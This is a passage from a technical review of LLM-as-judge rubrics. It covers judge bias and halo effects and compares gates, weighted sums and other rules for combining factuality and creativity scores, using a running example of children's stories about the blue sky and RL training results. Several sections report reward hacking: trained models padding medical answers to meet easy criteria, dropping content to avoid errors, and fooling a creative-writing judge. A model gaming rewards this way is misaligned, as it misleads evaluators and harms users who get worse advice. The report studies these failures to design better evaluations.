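Calibration against human scores can remove a judge's constant bias. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, although both judges' scores had about the same correlation with the human ones. Such differences in severity matter most when a rubric has a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed on their human scores but failed with one severe judge. Subtracting the judge's average bias, estimated from 100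 essays with human scores, cut that to 10 percent, but another 16 percent of all essays now passed when they should have failed. An average correction doesn't show whether a judge was too generous to a particular essay because it was charming.

### Grading one criterion at a time

A judge can grade the whole rubric in one request or each criterion in a separate request. Sunkavalli tested separate requests with six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the best direct evidence for any remedy, though the test was exploratory and Sunkavalli added it after the pre-registered study.

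Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, since a judge that graded each criterion at random would have no halo. Rao and Callison-Burch provide some evidence about accuracy from September 2026, when they ran three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion. The judges graded one criterion at a time, then the whole rubric at once. The study was mainly meant to test whether "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, could replace such judges at lower cost. Its main conclusions were the same in both modes. One was that different judges tend to make the same mistakes, so asking about each criterion separately didn't make the mistakes independent.

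Separate requests are therefore worth using when the scores for individual qualities matter, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that they increase costs much less than the number of extra requests would suggest. But a judge asked only about accuracy still reads the whole story, so good writing may still influence its score.

### Separate graders for each quality

Another option is to have one grader score accuracy and another score originality. Nobody seems to have tested this directly against a single grader who scores everything, and some evidence suggests it wouldn't be enough. The crowdworkers who marked errors in Hosking's study never rated overall quality, yet they still missed more errors in assertive answers.

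Using two different models as graders has a similar weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong verdicts that a decision model called Jev was most confident in. The other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. If one model misses the claim about the ocean, another may well miss it too. Separate graders are likely to help more if they also work from different material, such as a reference book for the accuracy grader and a collection of other stories about the sky for the originality grader.

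### Checking claims without the prose

The accuracy grader could also check a list of extracted claims, as in many tests of long answers, without seeing the story. For the story of the glass giant, it would receive only "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean", so the story's charm couldn't influence the grade. No published experiment seems to have measured whether hiding the prose reduces the halo effect.

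Checking extracted claims separately from the prose could plausibly help, because the checker never sees the tone. But the model that extracts the claims still reads the prose, and it may miss a false claim that fits smoothly into the story. It may also drop context that the checker needs, such as a "may" that marks a guess, or the giant's correction of a seagull who says that the sky reflects the ocean. A judge can also be wrong about bare facts. CREATE's judge rejected 23 percent of the true links it checked.

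An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would write charming, dull and assertive versions of the same explanation of the sky, and put the same false claim into half the copies of each. One group of judges would grade the full texts for accuracy, and another would check claims extracted from them. If the first group misses the false claim more often in the charming version than in the dull one, and the second doesn't, then hiding the prose keeps its charm from affecting whether judges catch errors. The copies without the false claim would show whether the second group also rejects more true statements than the first.

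## How can a rubric reward originality without letting it make up for errors?

A rubric can check accuracy first and give credit for originality only to answers that pass. This check causes some problems, because judges reject some true claims, and a story that explains nothing passes because it contains no errors. Most of these problems have workable fixes.

### Three stories under five rules

Suppose graders score three stories about the sky from 0 to 1 for factuality and for creativity. Story A, the accurate but dull one about the grandfather, gets 0.95 for factuality and 0.30 for creativity. Story B, the one about the glass giant that ends with the false claim about the ocean, gets 0.50 for factuality and 0.95 for creativity. Story C has the same giant, but he turns red every evening because the air scatters blue light away, and the ending explains this correctly apart from some small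 errors. It gets 0.90 for factuality and 0.80 for creativity.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.850 | C, B, A |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.475 | 0.720 | C, B, A |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | C, B, A |
| Gate: creativity if factuality is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | C, A, B |
| Factuality first, creativity only to break ties | – | – | – | A, C, B |

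The mean, the product and the minimum all put B above A, so a parent who used any of them to choose between the two would get the story with the wrong explanation. The mean lets creativity compensate for errors: B scores 0.45 lower than A on factuality but 0.65 higher on creativity, so it comes out ahead. The product allows this too, because more creativity raises the score whenever factuality is above zero.

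Taking the minimum prevents compensation, since B's score would stay at 0.50 even if its creativity were perfect. But B still beats A, because the minimum penalizes dullness as much as falsehood and A's creativity is lower than B's factuality. A good rule for this task therefore has to prevent compensation and also give accuracy priority, as the gate does.

### Why a heavier weight is not enough

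Giving factuality more weight only raises the amount of creativity needed to make up for an error. With 60 percent of the weight on factuality, A beats B by 0.69 to 0.68, but a story with 0.60 for factuality and 1.00 for creativity would get 0.76 and beat A. For a story with a factuality of 0.90 to always beat one with 0.89, factuality would need just over 99 percent of the weight, and creativity would hardly count.

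Squaring factuality before multiplying has the same weakness. It puts A ahead of B by 0.27 to 0.24, but B would win if its factuality were 0.55 instead of 0.50.

Weights are still the usual method. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that factual correctness must outweigh style. They label each criterion and give each label a fixed weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, a common or dangerous mistake that the answer should avoid. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

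Suppose a rubric for the sky story makes a correct explanation Essential, originality and suitable language Important, and humor Optional. A meets the criteria for explanation and language, so it scores 1.7 points out of 2.7. B meets every criterion except the correct explanation and also scores 1.7. The explanation is worth more than any other criterion, but less than the others combined. Adding a Pitfall criterion for misinformation would put A ahead, but adding two more Important criteria that only B meets would then put B ahead.

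A criterion's influence depends on how far apart the judge's scores are, as well as on its weight. On a clear criterion, a judge may give 0.9 to answers that meet it and 0.1 to those that don't, but on a vaguer one it may give 0.6 and 0.4. At equal weights, the clear criterion then has four times the influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when this imbalance favored the better answer, but only 86.4 percent when it favored the worse one. Rescaling the scores to remove the imbalance made the rankings less accurate overall, partly because it also magnified the judge's errors on the vaguer criteria.

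### Ranking by accuracy first

A lexicographic ranking compares answers on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. If factuality comes first, no amount of originality can make up for an error. But the rule puts the dull story A above C because A's factuality score is 0.05 higher, a difference that could easily be a judge's mistake.

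Using factuality levels instead of exact scores fixes this. If every story with a factuality of at least 0.9 counts as accurate, A and C tie on factuality, and creativity puts C first, as it does with the gate. The two rules still differ for stories that fail. The gate gives them all zero, while a lexicographic ranking with more levels would put a story with one error above a story with ten.

A simple list of criteria can't easily put factuality ahead of originality. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Rubrics* that judges usually apply each criterion separately and unconditionally. They instead give the judge a written procedure, which can specify when factuality takes priority and how to handle ties. On a test of choosing the best of several answers, Qwen3-8B was right 57.0 percent of the time without help, 50.6 percent with rubrics it had written itself, and 70.5 percent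 with such a procedure. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of putting factuality first, but it shows that a poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric.

Evaluators can also publish both scores without a total. None of the three stories beats another on both factuality and creativity, so the reader has to choose between them. Separate scores don't work for training, which needs a single reward for each answer.

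### Published gates

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) uses a gate to train models that answer questions about images. Its rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones, with weights from 1 to 3. Each criterion scores 0 if the answer fails it, 1 if the answer fully meets it, and something in between if the answer partly meets it. The total is a weighted sum, but it becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if the answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria.

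Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within a group of answers to the same question. The lowest score becomes 0.5, however high it was, unless all the scores are equal. An answer with the lowest score on two essential criteria therefore gets zero, even if it was nearly perfect on both. This may help training by making small differences visible, but it would be unfair in a published evaluation, where an answer's grade shouldn't depend on the other answers in its group.

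Averaged over 15 tests, models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models rewarded only for correct final answers. But the method changes several things at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

Gates also differ in how much credit they remove. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. In *RUBAS* (2026), breaking a strict criterion reduces the score only for the part of the rubric that contains it. A rubric for a sky story could use both kinds. A false explanation should cancel all credit because it defeats the purpose of the story, but a plot hole should reduce only the points for plot.

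*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides a rubric into two to five groups of criteria, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. To see what each rule rewards, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the scores changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the score by about one point under every rule, so only larger changes are informative.

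| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

With the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key advice but mentioned one more item could score about six points higher. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for mentioning things, but deleting the key advice still barely lowered the score. Even with failure clauses, the deletion lowered the score only as much as a superficial mention raised it. The groups' points are still added together, so one group can compensate for another. If a rubric must never let other points make up for a certain error, it needs a gate on the whole score.

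### Partial credit for criteria that depend on others

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a softer rule called GEAR, which accounts for links between criteria that a weighted sum ignores. Some criteria deserve credit only if another one is met, so an answer shouldn't earn points for using evidence well if the evidence is false. Penalties can be conditional too. A missing medical disclaimer, for example, matters only if the answer gives medical advice.

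In GEAR, a model reads the rubric in advance and marks which criteria depend on which. If f is the probability that a prerequisite holds and p is the judge's score for the criterion that depends on it, the adjusted score is

p × (f + (1 − f) × λ),

where λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the dependent criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each.

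Suppose creativity depends on factuality, and f is the factuality score. The table shows the average of factuality and adjusted creativity for the three stories.

| Link between creativity and factuality | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.850 |
| Weak (λ = 0.6) | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.834 |
| Strong (λ = 0.2) | 0.619 | 0.535 | 0.818 |
| Creativity counts only if the facts are right (λ = 0) | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.810 |

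B scores slightly higher than A when the link is weak, but lower when it is strong. B still gets more than half the points, so GEAR reduces how much originality can make up for errors but doesn't prevent it.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. Hard gating uses the same links as GEAR but cancels all dependent credit when a prerequisite fails. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 72.6 for GEAR, 66.4 for a weighted sum and 64.0 for hard gating. The results for Llama 3.1-8B were similar. In 300 cases labeled by people, GEAR kept 65 percent of the dependent credit that answers deserved, while hard gating kept 23 percent.

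This is good evidence against putting gates everywhere. The medical rubrics averaged 11 criteria and 11 links, and with hard gating a judge's mistake at any link could cancel credit the answer had earned. It is weaker evidence against a single gate on accuracy, which gives the judge far fewer chances to make such a mistake. The scores also measure how well answers satisfied rubrics, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their human evaluation did not have experts check the facts.

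Rubric writers can get part of the benefit without a formula by writing the conditions into the criteria. When Lv and colleagues did this and added up the points as usual, the two models' average rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. In a rubric for the sky story, "uses the science in a surprising way" could become "uses a correct explanation in a surprising way".

### Does the rule matter if the criteria are good?

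An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the choice of rule for combining criteria into a score makes little difference. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the rule. They tested a simple weighted average and an average that first combines related criteria, each with two ways of setting the weights. Depending on the rule, the better of two answers got the higher score 72.2 to 73.2 percent of the time with one judge and 71.3 to 73.3 percent with another. They conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the rule.

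But all four rules are weighted averages, not gates. The experiment shows that different averages of the same verdicts usually agree, which isn't surprising if the better answer meets most of the criteria that the worse one meets. The rule matters most when one answer is better on the essential criterion and worse on the rest, as A is compared with B. Such pairs may be too rare in an ordinary test to affect the average result.

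The evidence that criteria matter more is also modest. In a separate test, Qian and colleagues' best method of refining criteria raised accuracy from 48.1 to 49.9 percent, a gain about as large as the differences between their rules.

During training, a model can learn to produce the rare answers that a rule scores wrongly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum made medical answers less appropriate, and grouping the same criteria without rewording them reversed a third of the decline. A weighted average may therefore be good enough for ranking ordinary answers but unsafe as a reward.

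### When a gate rejects true claims

A gate that requires every claim to pass is much more sensitive to a judge's mistakes than a weighted sum is, because a single mistaken rejection fails the whole answer. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a judge's errors on different criteria tend to cancel out in a weighted sum if they are independent.

A gate meant to stop originality from excusing errors can favor a dull story with fewer claims if the judge sometimes rejects true ones. Wadhwa and colleagues' judge accepted only 77 percent of true links. If a similar judge checked a story with five true claims, and the judge's errors were independent, it would accept all five only 27 percent of the time (0.77⁵). If the gate gives zero to any story with a rejected claim, a story with five true claims and a creativity score of 0.80 would average 0.22. A dull story with one true claim and a creativity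 score of 0.30 would average 0.23.

In practice, the errors aren't independent, because that judge did worst on obscure facts. A story that repeats well-known facts would pass more than 27 percent of the time, while an original one whose plot depends on a less familiar fact, such as the blue sunsets on Mars, might pass less often.

The best remedy is to check rejected claims again, this time with sources. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) does this for scientific papers written by AI. One model extracts the claims and compares them with the original paper. A second model then uses the paper's text, code, figures and tables to recheck every claim the first marked as contradicted, and can overturn the verdict.

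Suppose the second check is right 90 percent of the time. A true claim would then pass with a probability of 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.9, or about 98 percent, and all five would pass 89 percent of the time. But more false claims would also pass. Wadhwa's judge missed 6 percent of false claims, and the second check would wrongly clear a tenth of those the judge caught, raising the share missed to about 15 percent. That might be too many for a medical leaflet, where a person should make the final decision.

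Giving the second judge sources doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an automated fact-checker made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed, and in 56 of those cases it had all the relevant evidence. It might help to require the second judge to quote the passage that contradicts the claim, so that a grader can check whether the passage does contradict it. If the judge can't find such a passage, it should mark the claim "unknown".

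### When a story passes by explaining nothing

Deleting the last line of story B would remove its only false claim about the real sky. The story would then pass the gate and score 0.95, more than C, although it would no longer teach the child anything. Models can also learn to reduce their errors by leaving out information, as in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they gave very short or uninformative answers.

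One remedy is to reward answers for containing more facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the formula

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R,

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that are supported, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. Here λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. The logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before, but a story with three true claims about light could still nearly double its score for detail by adding nine about tides.

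*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this weakness in a similar reward. True but irrelevant claims earned as much as relevant ones, because the part of the reward meant to measure relevance had little effect. About two-fifths of the long answers contained such filler.

It is safer to list the facts the answer must contain, as GAMUT does. A story about why the sky is blue should convey that sunlight is a mixture of colors, that air scatters blue light much more than red, and that blue light therefore reaches us from every part of the sky. A grader using this list gives no credit for facts about tides and fails a story that doesn't explain why the sky is blue.

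### When a small slip counts as much as a serious error

A gate that tolerates no errors would fail a good story for one wrong fact, such as sunlight taking an hour to reach the Earth instead of about eight minutes. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses an even stricter judge, which is told to fail an answer for any problem, including vagueness or a missing fact. Hardly any story that explains light to a six-year-old would pass, because it would have to leave things out.

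Allowing some errors doesn't solve this problem. If the gate required 90 percent of claims to be true, nine true statements about tides would get B through, and its creativity score of 0.95 would then beat C. A short story with three claims, one of them a harmless slip, would fail because only 67 percent of its claims are true.

The rubric should grade how serious each error is. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared 21 models and found that models with the same accuracy can differ tenfold in how often they make catastrophic errors. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* counts wrong numbers, invented results and incorrect descriptions of methods as major errors, and loose wording and overly strong generalizations as minor ones.

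*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) scores the severity of each claim as 0, 0.5 or 1, then gives more weight to errors about things that much else depends on, such as a central protein in a biological network. This suits the sky story fairly well, because an error about scattering ruins the explanation, while one about the speed of light doesn't. But harm to the reader should count separately. If the giant told children that they could safely look at the sun through blue glass, that would be the most dangerous claim in the story, even though it has little to do with why the sky is blue.

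### A complete rubric for the sky story

The rubric below is for a short story that teaches a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The graders work in this order:

1. List every sincere claim about the real world, keeping any context that affects its meaning, such as a "may" or a later correction. Leave out events that happen only in the story.
2. Check each claim against a reference book without reading the rest of the story. A second grader, with sources, reexamines every claim that the first one rejects.
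3. Grade each error as serious or a slip, and look for the three required facts.
4. Score the four creativity criteria in separate requests, even if the story has failed the accuracy check.
5. Combine the results.

The graders should check every claim instead of starting with a broad question such as "Is the science sound?" In another experiment by Qian and colleagues, a judge first decided which parts of a rubric an answer might have violated and then examined only those parts. When the violations were in several parts, the judge found exactly the right set of violations 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 23.9 percent when it checked every criterion separately.

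| Verdict on a claim | Meaning | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | The child learns a wrong reason for the blue sky, or could be harmed | "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean." | The story fails |
| Slip | The claim is wrong, but the explanation is still right | "Sunlight takes an hour to reach us." | Minus 1 point |
| Unknown | The graders can't settle it | An obscure claim with no good source | No effect, but a person reviews it |
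| Correct | The sources support it | "Air scatters blue light more than red." | No effect |

A story also fails if it never says that air scatters blue light more than red. Leaving out either of the other two required facts counts as a slip. Four slips count as a serious error, because the child would learn too much that is wrong. A story that gives the right explanation and then undermines it fails too, for example if a wise seagull tells the child that the real cause is the ocean.

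Each creativity criterion is worth up to 5 points. The table describes three levels, and graders can use the numbers in between. None of the criteria mentions truth, so an error doesn't count twice.

| Criterion | 0 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Most sky stories have it | A familiar idea with a new twist | Nothing like it in a large collection of sky stories |
| Surprise | Every event is predictable | One unexpected turn | An unexpected turn that makes sense afterward |
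| Plot | Events are unconnected or break the story's own rules | The story holds together, but some scenes add nothing | Every scene matters to the ending |
| Language | A six-year-old would be lost | A six-year-old can follow it with some help | A six-year-old can follow it easily and would enjoy it |

If a story passes, its total is its creativity points minus its slips, with a minimum of zero. If it fails, its total is zero, and the graders rank it against other failed stories by the number of serious errors. *HARPO* also distinguishes among failed answers by giving a larger penalty when more of the text is unsupported. The graders publish the errors and the creativity score along with the total.

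Suppose the grandfather in story A says that the sun is a million miles away, when it is about 93 million. The ending of story C says that air is mostly oxygen, when it is mostly nitrogen, and that sunlight takes an hour to reach Earth.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slips | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Required facts | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Idea | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Surprise | 0 | 4 | 5 |
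| Plot | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Language | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Creativity | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 0 (fails) | 14 |

C loses some points for plot and language because its scientific ending is longer and harder to follow, but it still wins easily. The rubric is designed to allow a little compensation, so one extra point for surprise can make up for a slip about the distance to the sun, but no number of points can make up for B's false explanation. B's author can also see from the published scores that the story needs a new ending but can keep its plot.

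Rubric writers should test a rubric on stories whose quality they already know before using it. As with plot holes, they could plant an error, such as the ocean claim, in several accurate stories and have the graders check both versions. They should also try the creativity criteria on strong, average and weak stories, because Qian and colleagues found that sensible-looking criteria don't always distinguish good answers from bad ones. But performance on examples isn't enough by itself, because when Qian and colleagues chose criteria only by how well they separated answers and how consistently judges applied them, about 18 percent of them didn't fit the task.

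## What happens when models are trained on both scores?

Models trained on both scores have usually improved on both, while models trained on only one often got worse on the other. It is harder to tell whether a gate works better than a weighted sum, because several experiments changed other things besides how the scores were combined. The clearest evidence against weighted sums comes from medical advice, and creative writing did not show the same problem.

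Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. A rule for combining scores therefore affects training only by changing how the rewards for answers to the same prompt compare.

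### A gate on unsupported statements

*HARPO*, an October 2026 paper from Huawei, tests a gate on faithfulness. Its researchers first trained a judge to mark every passage in an answer that the supplied source doesn't support. The judge also compares the writing with a reference answer, looking at qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and novelty. If the judge marks nothing, the reward is

1 + W,

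where W is the reward for writing. If it marks anything, the reward is

−(length of the marked text / length of the answer).

Suppose W runs from 0 to 1. With no unsupported statements, a dull summary might get a reward of 1.2 and a lively one 1.9. If a tenth of the lively summary is unsupported, its reward is −0.1, and better writing can't raise it.

The researchers compared this gate with three other rewards on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One reward counted only hallucinations, another scored only writing, and the third, an equal mixture, averaged the two. They tested the models on 831 documents to summarize, 2,556 questions about supplied documents, 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard general prompts. The last two columns are scores from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers with reference answers.

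| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucinations only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Equal mixture | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| Gate | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Training on only one score made the other much worse. The model trained only against hallucinations lost more than 40 percent of its creative-writing score, and the one trained only on writing hallucinated in three times as many summaries as before. The gate and the equal mixture both reduced hallucinations and improved creative writing. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but gated training improved both scores on all five models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the improvement is unlikely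 to be luck.

The gate's advantage over the equal mixture is less certain. It left hallucinations in 9 summaries, compared with 31 for the mixture, but did slightly worse on questions and creative writing. The two rules are also more alike than they seem, because the equal mixture always rewards a clean answer more than a flawed one, however well written the flawed one is. The hallucination part of its reward is 1 for a clean answer and below 0 for any other, while the writing part is at most 1, so a clean answer gets at least 0.5 and a flawed one gets less. The mixture does give flawed answers credit for good writing, which affects how they compare with each other.

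The order of the training data may explain more than the gate does. In the gated training, creative-writing prompts made up 95 percent of the data at the start and 5 percent at the end. The researchers also tried the gate with two other schedules.

| Schedule, all with the gate | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing first | 1.08% | 27.54% |
| Fixed proportions | 4.09% | 23.65% |
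| Creative writing last | 9.64% | 34.30% |

The gate did slightly worse than the equal mixture on both scores when the proportions were fixed. When creative writing came last, the model hallucinated in more summaries than it had before any training. The researchers describe their comparison with the equal mixture as one between complete training setups, so they seem to have changed the schedule as well as the gate.

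The judge is another weakness, because it both gave the rewards and measured the hallucinations. It caught only 61 percent of the summaries that people had labeled as containing unsupported statements. The true hallucination rates are therefore probably higher than the table shows, and training may have favored errors that the judge misses. The judge also learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard, which supplied the creative-writing test. A high score on that test can be misleading in any case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a model that won 89.6 percent of its creative-writing comparisons there with outputs that fooled the judge.

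The judge checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources, so even a perfect judge would pass a summary that repeated its source's mistakes. The tests checked summaries for hallucinations and stories for quality, but they didn't check any text for both, so they don't show whether the model could write an original story about the sky that also explains it correctly.

### Creative writing with checked requirements

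In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on creative writing tasks with requirements a judge can check, such as word limits, formats and exact phrases. One task was to answer a patient's thank-you letter as a doctor, beginning and ending the reply with given sentences. A model trained only on writing quality wrote a warm reply but left out the required opening. A model trained on the average of quality and compliance scores included both sentences, but the text between them was formulaic.

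RLMR subtracts a penalty from the writing score of every text that breaks a requirement. The penalty is just large enough to put each of those texts below the group's average by a set margin. Suppose a model writes four stories with a limit of 200 words. Their writing scores are 9, 8, 5 and 3, and only the best one is too long. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 5, which lowers the 9 to 4 and the group's average to 5. Training then discourages the long story, which it would have encouraged most if it had used the writing score alone.

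This rule is milder than a gate that gives a failed story zero. The long story, now at 4, still ranks above the story that scored 3 and kept to the limit. The rule ensures that training never encourages breaking a requirement, but not that it penalizes this more than bad writing.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Two tests measure writing, one with a score out of 10 and one with the share of comparisons won against a reference text. The other two measure how well the model follows instructions.

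| Training | WritingBench (quality) | WriteEval (wins) | ComplexBench (instructions) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

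The full method also filters the training data, dropping prompts whose answers all score very high, all score very low or all break a requirement. The row without filtering is therefore the fairest comparison with the average, and that version does better on all four tests. But the rule accounts for only about a quarter of the full method's gain on WritingBench (0.21 of 0.80 points), and filtering for the rest.

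Human judgments were less decisive. In direct comparisons on 200 prompts, people preferred RLMR's text to that of the model trained on the average 33.5 percent of the time, and the rest were ties or losses. The paper also reports the writing-only model's WritingBench score inconsistently, as 7.05 in a table and 6.35 in the text.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to write better while following strict requirements, but it doesn't show that the same rule would work for factual accuracy. A judge can check a word limit or an opening sentence from the text alone, but it needs outside evidence to check whether air scatters blue light.

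### Why a sum pays for easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests what goes wrong when a rubric adds up many small criteria. With equal weights, a medical answer earns as much for reminding a patient to drink water as for correctly deciding whether the patient needs to go to the hospital. Reminders are much easier to produce, so training can raise the reward fastest by adding them.

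Suppose three criteria are worth one point each. A model makes the right decision about the hospital 10 percent of the time, and it includes each of two simple reminders 90 percent of the time. If the reward is the sum of the points, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.1. Now suppose the model gets all three points if it meets every criterion and none otherwise. If the probabilities are independent, its expected reward is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.243. Making the right decision 20 percent of the time would add another 0.243, nine times as much as the 0.027 it would gain by always including one of the reminders.

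The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on a sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case.

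ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups, each with a failure clause. The table compares it with other rewards. Every result except the untrained model's is an average of three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with the maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
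| Same criteria, which must hold together in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights hardly helped. Requiring all the same criteria to be met at once recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. But partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against adding up small criteria, but it doesn't show that all-or-nothing credit is the best replacement.

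No combination rule alone restored appropriateness to its original level. ProRubric still adds up the groups' points, so it still rewards extra material, and training with it produced answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from the original, helped. At a moderate setting, appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage was 30.5. With the same penalty, the sum reached only 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

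### Missing criteria as another cause

The rubrics may also have left out important faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on summed medical rubric scores from a strong judge. Three other judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

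Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mix of criteria in the rubrics was the cause. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9 percent to criteria that check correctness or forbid something. A model can meet many criteria of the first kind by adding claims, whether or not they are true. The experiment didn't vary the mix of criteria, so it can't establish that the mix was the cause.

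*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides evidence for both explanations. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. ProRubric scored 36.8 without that criterion and 43.1 with it. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some of this gain comes from training on what the test measures. Still, developers have good reason to improve both the list of criteria and the rule for combining them.

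### Creative writing did not collapse

The same researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and compared them by scoring their answers on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding repetition, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model in points out of 100.

| Kind of task | Sum | ProRubric |
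|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even when the model was trained on the sum, and other tests also showed this. Training on the sum raised the model's WritingBench score from 49.2 to 64.6 out of 100, and training with ProRubric raised it to 67.1. Two judges who saw no rubric almost never preferred the untrained model's writing to the sum-trained model's. So training on a summed rubric doesn't always make answers worse, and the medical result is a poor predictor of the effect on stories.

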